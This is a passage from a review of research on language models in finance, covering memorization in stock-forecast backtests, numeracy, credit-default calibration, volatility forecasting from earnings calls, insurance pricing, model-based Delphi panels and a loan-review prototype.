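A positive d means the forecasts work better where the model remembers more, which is a sign of contamination. For news headlines, a one-step rise in the forecast was associated with a 0.21 percentage point higher next-day return. Where recall was one standard deviation higher, the effect grew by 0.067 points, or about a third. Average recall fell almost to zero just after the training data ended in December 2023, and d was no longer significant for 2024. A similar test on corporate investment gave a smaller effect of 12%.

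The method is cheap, but it needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which not every provider offers. Also, a d near zero doesn't prove that a model remembers nothing. Anyone running the test should do these steps in order:

1. Ask the date-only question for every company and date in the backtest.
2. Check that recall drops after the model's training cutoff. If it doesn't, the question is measuring something else, such as a habit of answering "up".
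3. Run the regression and look at d.
4. Repeat the forecast on dates after the cutoff, even if there are few of them.

A model's published knowledge cutoff may be wrong. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) cites evidence that a model's knowledge can end months before the date its developer reports, and *FinCutBench* (2026) was built to measure when a model's financial knowledge ends. Some tests don't control for the cutoff. *LiveOption* (2026) uses historical market data from 2025, but one of its eight models has a cutoff in January 2026 and four have no cutoff on record. The study warns that the models may recall outcomes.

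Other researchers try to remove the memory. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, find a prompt that brings out what a model remembers and reduce its influence on the model's answers. In tests on five very large companies, this cut one model's simulated returns by 67% on dates in its training period. Returns in 2025 barely changed for the three larger models, as expected if the method mainly removes memory. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a new model from scratch for each cutoff year, which is more expensive.

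Leaks can also come from the data. For example, an article published two days after an earnings announcement often describes how the share reacted. *The New Quant* (Fu, 2025) recommends always testing on dates later than the training data, leaving a gap between the two, and comparing the results with simple baselines.

### Forecasts after the cutoff

The safest way to test a forecast is to record it before the outcome occurs. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a language model search the web every trading day from April 2025 to January 2026 and score each company in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, from −5 to 5. They bought shares in the 20 highest-scoring companies at the next market opening and sold them a day later.

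That portfolio gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index. After adjustment for six factors known to affect returns, it earned 0.184% a day, 2.46 times the standard error. The lowest-scoring shares did no worse than the market, and the advantage shrank quickly when the portfolio held more than 20 companies. Chen and Pu estimate that trading costs would take less than a tenth of the gain.

This is good evidence that the model did not simply recall the returns. But the test covered only nine months of a rising market, and the result depends on the choice of 20 companies. *FINCOSMOS* cites research showing that short test periods overstate the returns of such strategies. Because the model chose its own sources, the experiment also can't show whether its gains came from numbers, news or the tone of what it read.

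Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, tested frontier models on decisions from May 2025 to June 2026. The test was not live, but the models could only look up prices and news from before each decision. A forecast earned 100 points if it matched the actual return and none if it got the direction wrong. Predicting +3% when the share rose 5% earned 75. The baseline was momentum, a simple rule that predicts recent price trends will continue.

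| Decisions in March–June 2026 | Selected tasks (130) | All tasks (412) |
|---|---|---|
| 30-billion-parameter model trained to forecast | 54.2 | 35.2 |
| Momentum | 42.5 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.6 | 38.6 | 26.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.2 | 25.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 28.1 | 19.3 |

The three frontier models beat momentum over the whole period, with scores of 45.5 to 52.4 against 42.0. But their scores fell by 15 to 45 points between the earliest months and the latest, while momentum's stayed level. Memorized outcomes would produce this pattern, because all three models came out between June and August 2026 and their training data probably covered 2025 more fully than later months. Guo and colleagues did not test that explanation, so a change in the market could also have caused the fall.

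The frontier models also predicted a rise in about 70% of cases, but only 51% of the shares rose. The models' median forecast was about 40% as large as the actual move. The model in the top row was trained to forecast on outcomes up to December 2023, and its score fell by only 2 or 3 points over the test period. The selected tasks are easier because the group kept only cases in which the evidence pointed towards what later happened. The column with all tasks is therefore fairer, and the trained model still led there.

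### Does better numeracy improve prediction?

Khaybullina (2026), in *Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts*, comes closest to separating reading a number from using it. She wrote artificial earnings announcements that kept actual earnings the same but changed analysts' expectations. For example, earnings of $2.00 a share beat a forecast of $1.70 and miss one of $2.30. She also switched the recent price trend between up and down and the accompanying comments between cheerful and gloomy.

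Six small models first had to classify whether the company had beaten expectations, then forecast whether its shares would do well the next day. The last three columns show how far each change moved the probability of a positive forecast, in percentage points.

| Model | Recognized a beat or miss | Beating expectations | Cheerful comments | Rising price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 55.2% | −0.2 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
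| TinyLlama-1.1B | 54.2% | −0.1 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.5% | −0.2 | 30.4 | 16.6 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 51.0% | −0.1 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 84.4% | 6.6 | 45.0 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8% | 86.8 | 9.8 | 10.7 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The four models that were worst at reading the earnings result ignored it in their forecasts, and the best one relied on it heavily. Being able to read the result isn't enough, since Phi-3.5-mini usually recognized a beat but its forecasts depended far more on comments that contained no facts. The announcements were invented, so the experiment can't show whether any forecast would have been right.

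Numeracy is probably necessary for using figures, but nobody has shown that improving it beyond a basic level makes forecasts better. The case for numeracy is that a model that can't tell $1.70 from $2.30 can't use an earnings surprise, and that NumHTML improved slightly at every horizon. But the gain from fundamentals in the 10-Q study came from comparisons that someone else had calculated, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 lost to a momentum rule in the latest months despite much better arithmetic than any model in the table above.

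An experiment could isolate the effect of numeracy by making two copies of a model whose training text ends at a known date, such as one from *DatedGPT*. One copy would train on reading, comparing and calculating with figures, and the other on the same amount of financial text without such exercises. A private test would confirm that only the first had become better with numbers. Both would then rank companies from filings published after the cutoff, once with the raw figures and once with growth rates and comparisons already calculated. If numeracy matters, the first copy should rank companies more accurately from the raw figures, and its lead should shrink when the calculations are supplied.

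The experiment would need a lot of data. The 10-Q study needed about 1,300 filing days over 24 years to distinguish an effect of 0.0089 from noise. A live test on new American quarterly reports alone could take just as long, so the model with an old cutoff is essential, and filings from several countries would help.

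## Using figures to estimate risk

An investor who buys the shares a model ranks highest needs only the ranking. A lender also needs to know how likely each borrower is to default, because the interest rate and the money set aside for losses depend on it. Banks calculate the expected loss on a loan as

expected loss = probability of default × loss given default × exposure

Loss given default is the share of the debt that the lender fails to recover after a default, and exposure is the amount owed at the time of default. For a $10 million loan with a 2% probability of default and a 45% loss given default, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.45 × 10,000,000 = $90,000. If a model estimates the probability at 1.4%, the expected loss comes out at $63,000. A bank that relied on this estimate for 100 such loans would plan for losses of $6.3 million but lose $9 million on average.

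A model may rank borrowers perfectly by default risk and still underestimate the losses. Suppose three borrowers have true default probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4%, and the model gives 0.7%, 1.4% and 2.8%. The order is right, but every expected loss is 30% too low.

Risk models need separate tests for discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a model ranks risky borrowers above safe ones. It is usually measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match what happens, so that about 2 in 100 loans with a predicted probability of 2% default. Multiplying every probability from a well-calibrated model by 0.7 would make it underestimate risk but leave its AUC unchanged, because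 the ranking stays the same.

### A borrower's record as text

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) gave language models loan applications and asked for the probability that each borrower would repay in full. The data covered 396,000 loans from LendingClub, an American online lender, with 21 details for each loan, such as income, debt and interest rate. They compared the models with LightGBM, a program that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. This method, called boosted trees, has long been the strongest for this kind of data.

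LightGBM reached an AUC of 0.73. The language models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, scored 0.67 (Gemma), 0.65 (Llama) and 0.61 (Qwen). Combining LightGBM with Gemma gave 0.70, worse than LightGBM alone.

LightGBM was trained on about 317,000 loans with known outcomes. The language models were given no examples, but each application included LendingClub's own grade from A to G, which already ranks borrowers by risk. In the published comparison, all three language models gave this grade more weight than any other input. LightGBM relied most on the finer sub-grade, which has 35 steps from A1 to G5.

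A higher interest rate lowered the language models' estimates of repayment but raised LightGBM's. LendingClub charges higher rates on loans with riskier grades, so a model that lowers its estimate for both the grade and the rate may count the same risk twice, even though lowering it for a higher rate sounds more sensible than raising it.

AlMarri and colleagues asked for probabilities but reported only ranking scores, so their results don't show whether loans given an 80% chance of repayment were repaid about 80% of the time.

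In *LendNova*, Shamsi, Novokmet and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, rather than only prompting one, using a credit bureau's coded files for about one million Canadians. A program translates the codes into plain English, and three copies of FinBERT, a version of BERT trained on financial text, turn each person's accounts, credit applications and collections into vectors. A small network then estimates the chance that, within 18 months, the person falls 90 days behind on a new credit card or the lender writes off the debt. Fewer than 5% of customers had either outcome.

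The system's AUC was 3.63% below that of the bureau's own credit score, which was about 0.8. The group argues that reading raw records is cheaper than buying the bureau's prepared measures, but it keeps the costs confidential. In the system's best version, a program calculated how long before the application each event had happened and supplied the shortest, longest and average gaps as values separate from the text.

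The group reports no calibration. It also gave defaults extra weight in training because they were rare, which tends to push up every estimated probability of default.

### Models pretrained on tables

A newer kind of model learns from tables instead of text. To train TabPFN, the best-known example, a program generates a rule that links some columns to an outcome, uses the rule to fill a table, and hides the outcome in some rows. The network trains on millions of these tables, predicting the hidden outcomes from the rows where the outcome is shown. To use it, a bank supplies its past loans with their outcomes, along with the new applications. The network returns probabilities for the new applications in one pass, without further training.

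| | Language model | Model pretrained on tables |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Text | Mostly invented tables |
| How a figure arrives | As tokens | As a value |
| Basis for judging a borrower | Patterns from text, plus the prompt | Past loans with known outcomes |
| Order of the rows | Affects the reading | Has no meaning |
| Output | A written numeral | A probability for each outcome |

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of 1,000 to 532,428 loans each. Models pretrained on tables took the first four places. The table gives the average results of the top two and of CatBoost, the strongest boosted-tree program.

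| Model | AUC | Average predicted default rate |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 1.42 points too low |
| TabICLv2 | 0.760 | 0.68 points too low |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 1.27 points too high |

TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best but underestimated the default rate in all 14 sets. The average default rate was 22.1%, and its estimates were about 6% below the true figure, so expected losses based on them would also be about 6% too low. The error could be quite different on a portfolio where only 2% of borrowers default.

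Logistic regression, a much older method, was off by only 0.08 points on average because the standard fitting procedure makes its predicted probabilities add up to the number of defaults in the training data. The average prediction is therefore right unless conditions change. TabPFN's training on invented tables includes no such step for a bank's own loans.

TabPFN-3's lead was largest where data was scarce. With 750 loans it scored 0.700 and CatBoost 0.677. When Baesens and colleagues removed defaulted loans until only 0.25% of those left had defaulted, TabPFN-3 scored 0.718 and CatBoost 0.683. They judged that experiment by AUC, so it doesn't show whether the underestimate gets worse when defaults are rare. TabPFN-3 also predicted loss given default better than the other methods. It explained 54% of the variation, and CatBoost explained 49%.

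### Correcting the probabilities

Banks usually rank borrowers with one model and set the default rates in a separate calibration step. A simple calibration multiplies every borrower's odds by the same factor, which keeps the borrowers in the same order. Odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability, so a probability of 1.4% gives odds of 0.0142 and 2% gives odds of 0.0204. Raising 1.4% to 2% therefore takes a factor of 0.0204 ÷ 0.0142 = 1.44. The same factor raises the odds of a borrower at 5% from 0.0526 to 0.0756, which is a probability of 7.0%.

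A bank needs enough past defaults to work out how much to correct a model's risk estimates. Among 1,000 loans with a true default rate of 2%, chance alone would usually produce anything from 11 to 29 defaults. If a model predicted 14 defaults and 20 occurred, the bank couldn't tell whether the model was badly calibrated or the year was unlucky. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so the real uncertainty is larger.

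### Volatility from earnings calls

Volatility is the standard deviation of a share's returns, and investors use it as a measure of risk. For returns of +1.2%, −0.8% and +4.6%, it is 2.2%. Researchers who predict volatility from earnings calls usually predict its logarithm, so their errors are easier to understand as ratios. A mean squared error of 0.700 means a typical error of √0.700 = 0.84. If the logarithm is natural, that is a factor of e^0.84 = 2.3, so when the forecast is 2%, the actual volatility could easily be 0.9% or 4.6%.

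*Enhancing Volatility Forecasting in Financial Markets* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model forecasts volatility better after it is trained to identify what the figures in earnings calls refer to. This matters because a 20% fall in revenue means something very different from a 20% fall in costs. The model was trained on 6,735 examples. The table shows the mean squared error of the forecasts with and without this training.

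| Days after the call | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.730 | 0.700 |
| 7 | 0.353 | 0.322 |
| 15 | 0.253 | 0.252 |
| 30 | 0.186 | 0.207 |

At three days, the typical error fell from a factor of 2.35 to 2.31. At 30 days, the training made the forecast worse. The gains also don't show whether the model can use the size of the numbers. Shi and colleagues replaced numerals with a placeholder to keep the tokenizer from splitting them, so by their description the forecasting model received the words around each figure but not its value.

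NumHTML, which did train on the sizes of numbers, had an average error of 0.31 on the same collection of calls, compared with 0.40 for the earlier model that treated numbers as words. Yu, Liu and He (2024) report these figures in *Same Company, Same Signal*, but they doubt that transcripts add much. They collected 1,800 calls, 20 from each of 90 companies, and forecast volatility by averaging the volatility that followed earlier calls. This method needs no training or transcript, and it beat every transcript-based model on both the new calls and the older collections.

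Yu and colleagues found that the models represented earnings-call transcripts from the same company similarly, and that their forecasts closely followed each company's past volatility. The models had mostly learned to identify the company, probably because a share like Tesla's tends to move more after a call than Johnson & Johnson's does. To support a claim that a model estimates risk from the figures in a call, researchers should first show that it beats a forecast based on the company's own average volatility.

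The older collections also contain some wrong dates. If a company reports before the market opens on Tuesday, its shares react on Tuesday, and a calculation that starts on Wednesday misses the biggest move.

### Insurance prices from descriptions

An insurer estimates how many claims a policy will produce in a year, much as a lender estimates a default rate. In the study of French motorists by Blier-Wong and Kusmenko, described earlier, the language model supplied only vectors, not prices. The same description always gave the same result.

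The data covered 676,782 policies with about one claim for every ten years of cover. The error below is the Poisson deviance, which measures how far predicted claim counts are from actual ones, so lower is better.

| Policies used for training | Usual pricing model | Best model using vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.496 | 0.324 |
| 10,000 | 0.337 | 0.318 |
| 500,000 | 0.321 | 0.312 |

The results in the right-hand column are slightly optimistic, because the best of twelve versions was chosen after the test results were known. With 500,000 policies, boosted trees on the original table reached 0.315, so a large insurer would gain very little from the vectors.

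Two further tests suggest that the vectors captured the numbers poorly. When a program first sorted the figures into verbal bands, so that a density of 1,020 people per square kilometre became something like "high-density urban area", the error fell from 0.326 to 0.321. Removing the driver's age from the descriptions also reduced the error slightly, whereas removing it from the usual model increased the error. But the vector model did use some of the figures, because it got worse without the car's age or the driver's claims record.

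### Asking a model for the probability

Many risks have no table of past cases. The standard way to estimate them is the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, read an anonymous summary of each other's reasons and revise. This often takes three or four months. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the experts with five copies of a language model, each with a different role, such as malware analyst or compliance officer.

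The estimates were checked against quantities with known answers. Three cybersecurity benchmarks record how often various AI agents complete hacking tasks. The panel received the results of all the agents but one, with descriptions, and estimated the missing result. The averages for the two leading models tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other agents' results was off by 12 to 20 points.

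Their calibration errors were smaller, between 1.6 and 4.1 points. This measure groups similar forecasts and compares each group's average with the average result, so overestimates and underestimates within a group can cancel out.

The panels also did well on questions with no true answer. When asked how likely attackers would be to build working malware with AI help, GPT-5.1 differed from one panel of human experts by 5 points on average, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

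The models' skill at predicting benchmark results came from already knowing which agents were probably stronger, and the numbers alone were of little use. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the agents' names but left the numbers, the correlation with the true results on one benchmark fell from 0.97 to −0.22. A panel that guesses near the average of the remaining results would produce a negative correlation, because leaving out a high result lowers the average of the others.

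### Why rare losses are harder

An error of 1.6 percentage points hardly matters for an agent that succeeds half the time, but for a borrower with a 2% probability of default, it could mean an estimate anywhere from 0.4% to 3.6%. The expected loss on the $10 million loan would then be between $18,000 and $162,000.

In the benchmark test, the panel could also compare the missing agent with 9 to 22 others whose results were known. For a rare loss, such as the failure of a large bank, there may be no comparable cases. On one benchmark, the largest error came where the missing agent had done better than every agent shown, and a rare loss usually also falls outside the range of known cases.

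The models' own plausible ranges don't solve the problem, because they contained the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases. Agreement within a panel is weak evidence too, because five copies of one model don't give five independent opinions. After the panelists had read each other's reasons, estimates from different roles on the same model differed by only 0.5 points, while estimates from the same role on different models still differed by 4.4 points.

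A misunderstood definition can cause a larger error than a poor guess. In Lorenz and Fritz's study of ransomware, panelists were told that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was about the amount paid by victims who pay, but four of the five panelists on each model started from the average over all victims, 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000. A risk model that multiplied this by the payment rate again would arrive at $49,500. When Lorenz and Fritz restated the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human experts'.

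The same mistake is possible with loans, because loss given default applies only to borrowers who default. In the opening example, the average loss over all borrowers is 0.02 × 0.45 = 0.9% of the debt. A model that used 0.9% as the loss given default would calculate an expected loss of $1,800 instead of $90,000.

### A scale error and a sign error in a risk figure

Misread figures also end up in risk estimates, where they can be harder to recognize. Suppose a company wants to borrow $10 million, and its accounts, in thousands of dollars, show revenue of 48,000, a pre-tax result of (1,200) and total assets of 40,000. An invented but typical model calculates the default probability p from the company's size and profitability:

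ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = −0.80 − 0.2 × ln(revenue in dollars) − 15 × (pre-tax result ÷ assets)

With the correct figures, the right-hand side is −0.80 − 0.2 × 17.69 − 15 × (−0.03) = −3.89, which gives a probability of 2.0%. The table shows what happens if a language model misses the heading or the parentheses. The loss given default is 45% as before.

| Reading of the accounts | Right-hand side | Probability of default | Expected loss |
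|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | −3.89 | 2.0% | $90,000 |
| Thousands read as dollars | −2.51 | 7.5% | $340,000 |
| (1,200) read as 1,200 | −4.79 | 0.8% | $37,000 |
| Both errors | −3.41 | 3.2% | $145,000 |

The logarithm reduces the effect of the scale error. Revenue is wrong by a factor of 1,000, but the probability rises by a factor of less than four, to a value that many real companies have. The ratio of income to assets stays correct because both figures are wrong by the same factor. With both errors, the probability looks even more ordinary.

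If the exposure were misread in the same way, the expected loss would be $90 and someone would notice. The sign error is the most dangerous of the four readings because it makes a loss-making company look safer than it is, and a lender has little reason to recheck an application that looks good. A program can catch both mistakes before the formula runs by recalculating the pre-tax result from the lines above it and comparing revenue with last year's accounts.

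### CredWise: a statistical model for the number, a language model for the rest

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026), a prototype for reviewing loan applications, estimates the chance of default with XGBoost, another boosted-tree program, instead of the language model. A second step calibrates the estimate, and a standard method called SHAP calculates how much each input raised or lowered it. Other parts of the system find the relevant lending rules and query a database of past loans. A routing step sends each question to the right part, and a final layer combines the evidence for a person, who makes the decision.

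Tiwari trained XGBoost on LendingClub loans issued up to 2016 and tested it on loans from 2018. The calibration step was essential because the model's raw probabilities had a calibration error of 28.6 points. The error was probably so large because the training gave extra weight to defaults. If that weight made defaults count as much as repaid loans, the model would put a borrower with a true risk of 20% at about 50%. Calibration cut the error to 5.9 points and lowered one applicant's estimated probability of default from 90% to 61%.

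Even so, 5.9 points is a lot when only 15.75% of the test loans defaulted. The calibrator used data from earlier years, when the default rate was higher, so it probably overestimated the risk. The 2018 rate is also doubtful because the test includes only loans that had already been repaid or written off. LendingClub loans run for three or five years, so most of those issued in 2018 were probably still open.

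The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. The calibrated model scored 0.1273. Giving every applicant the actual 2018 default rate, which no lender could have known in advance, would have scored 0.1327. Using the 19.7% rate of the training years would have scored 0.1343. By this measure, the model's probabilities were only about 5% better than a constant guess, although its AUC was a respectable 0.71.

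Tiwari did not test having a language model estimate the probability, so the case for dividing the work this way depends on other evidence. One reason is accuracy, which AlMarri and colleagues' results support, though only for small models from 2024 prompted without examples. Another is repeatability, since a stored statistical model always gives the same probability for the same applicant.

A third reason is that a language model's explanation may not match how an estimate was produced. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the predictions of credit models. When the prompt included a ranking of the inputs that had mattered most, the language models almost always reproduced it. When they had to work out the ranking themselves, it usually matched the actual one poorly.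 Examples helped with logistic regression but not consistently with XGBoost, whose inputs interact. CredWise needs a language model only to reproduce a supplied ranking, which is close to copying.

Language models can also misdescribe their own estimates. In a study by AlMarri and colleagues, Gemma's explanation was that more debt relative to income makes repayment less likely, but at high debt levels its estimates moved the other way.

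The language side of CredWise has had little testing. The router handled 43 of 45 requests correctly. The search for lending rules was tested on 28 questions and the database part on six. Tiwari ran the whole process on one applicant and checked that the required evidence was present and correctly connected. A summary could still misquote a probability, so it is safer for a program to insert the 61% than for a language model to write it.

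### What a bank has to validate

Bank regulators look at discrimination and calibration, and expect banks to compare past predictions with outcomes and watch for changes over time. In the United States, lenders must also give reasons for certain credit decisions, such as refusals. A fluent explanation that doesn't match the model's calculation would be a poor basis for those reasons.

Baesens and colleagues point out that current supervision largely assumes that each bank builds and validates its own model. A pretrained model makes this harder, because the bank didn't train it and the supplier may change it. They suggest validating three things: the pretrained model itself, the way the bank uses it on its own borrowers, and every later change. Supervisors or suppliers could do some of the validation of the pretrained model once for all banks, but only the bank can check whether the probabilities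 fit its own loans.

A language model's prompt needs validating along with the model itself. In the insurance study, adding any field that wasn't in the standard description changed the output. A bank that gives applications to a model as text would therefore need to keep the template fixed and repeat its tests whenever the wording changes. A new version of the model also needs its own calibration check, even if it ranks borrowers better than the old one.
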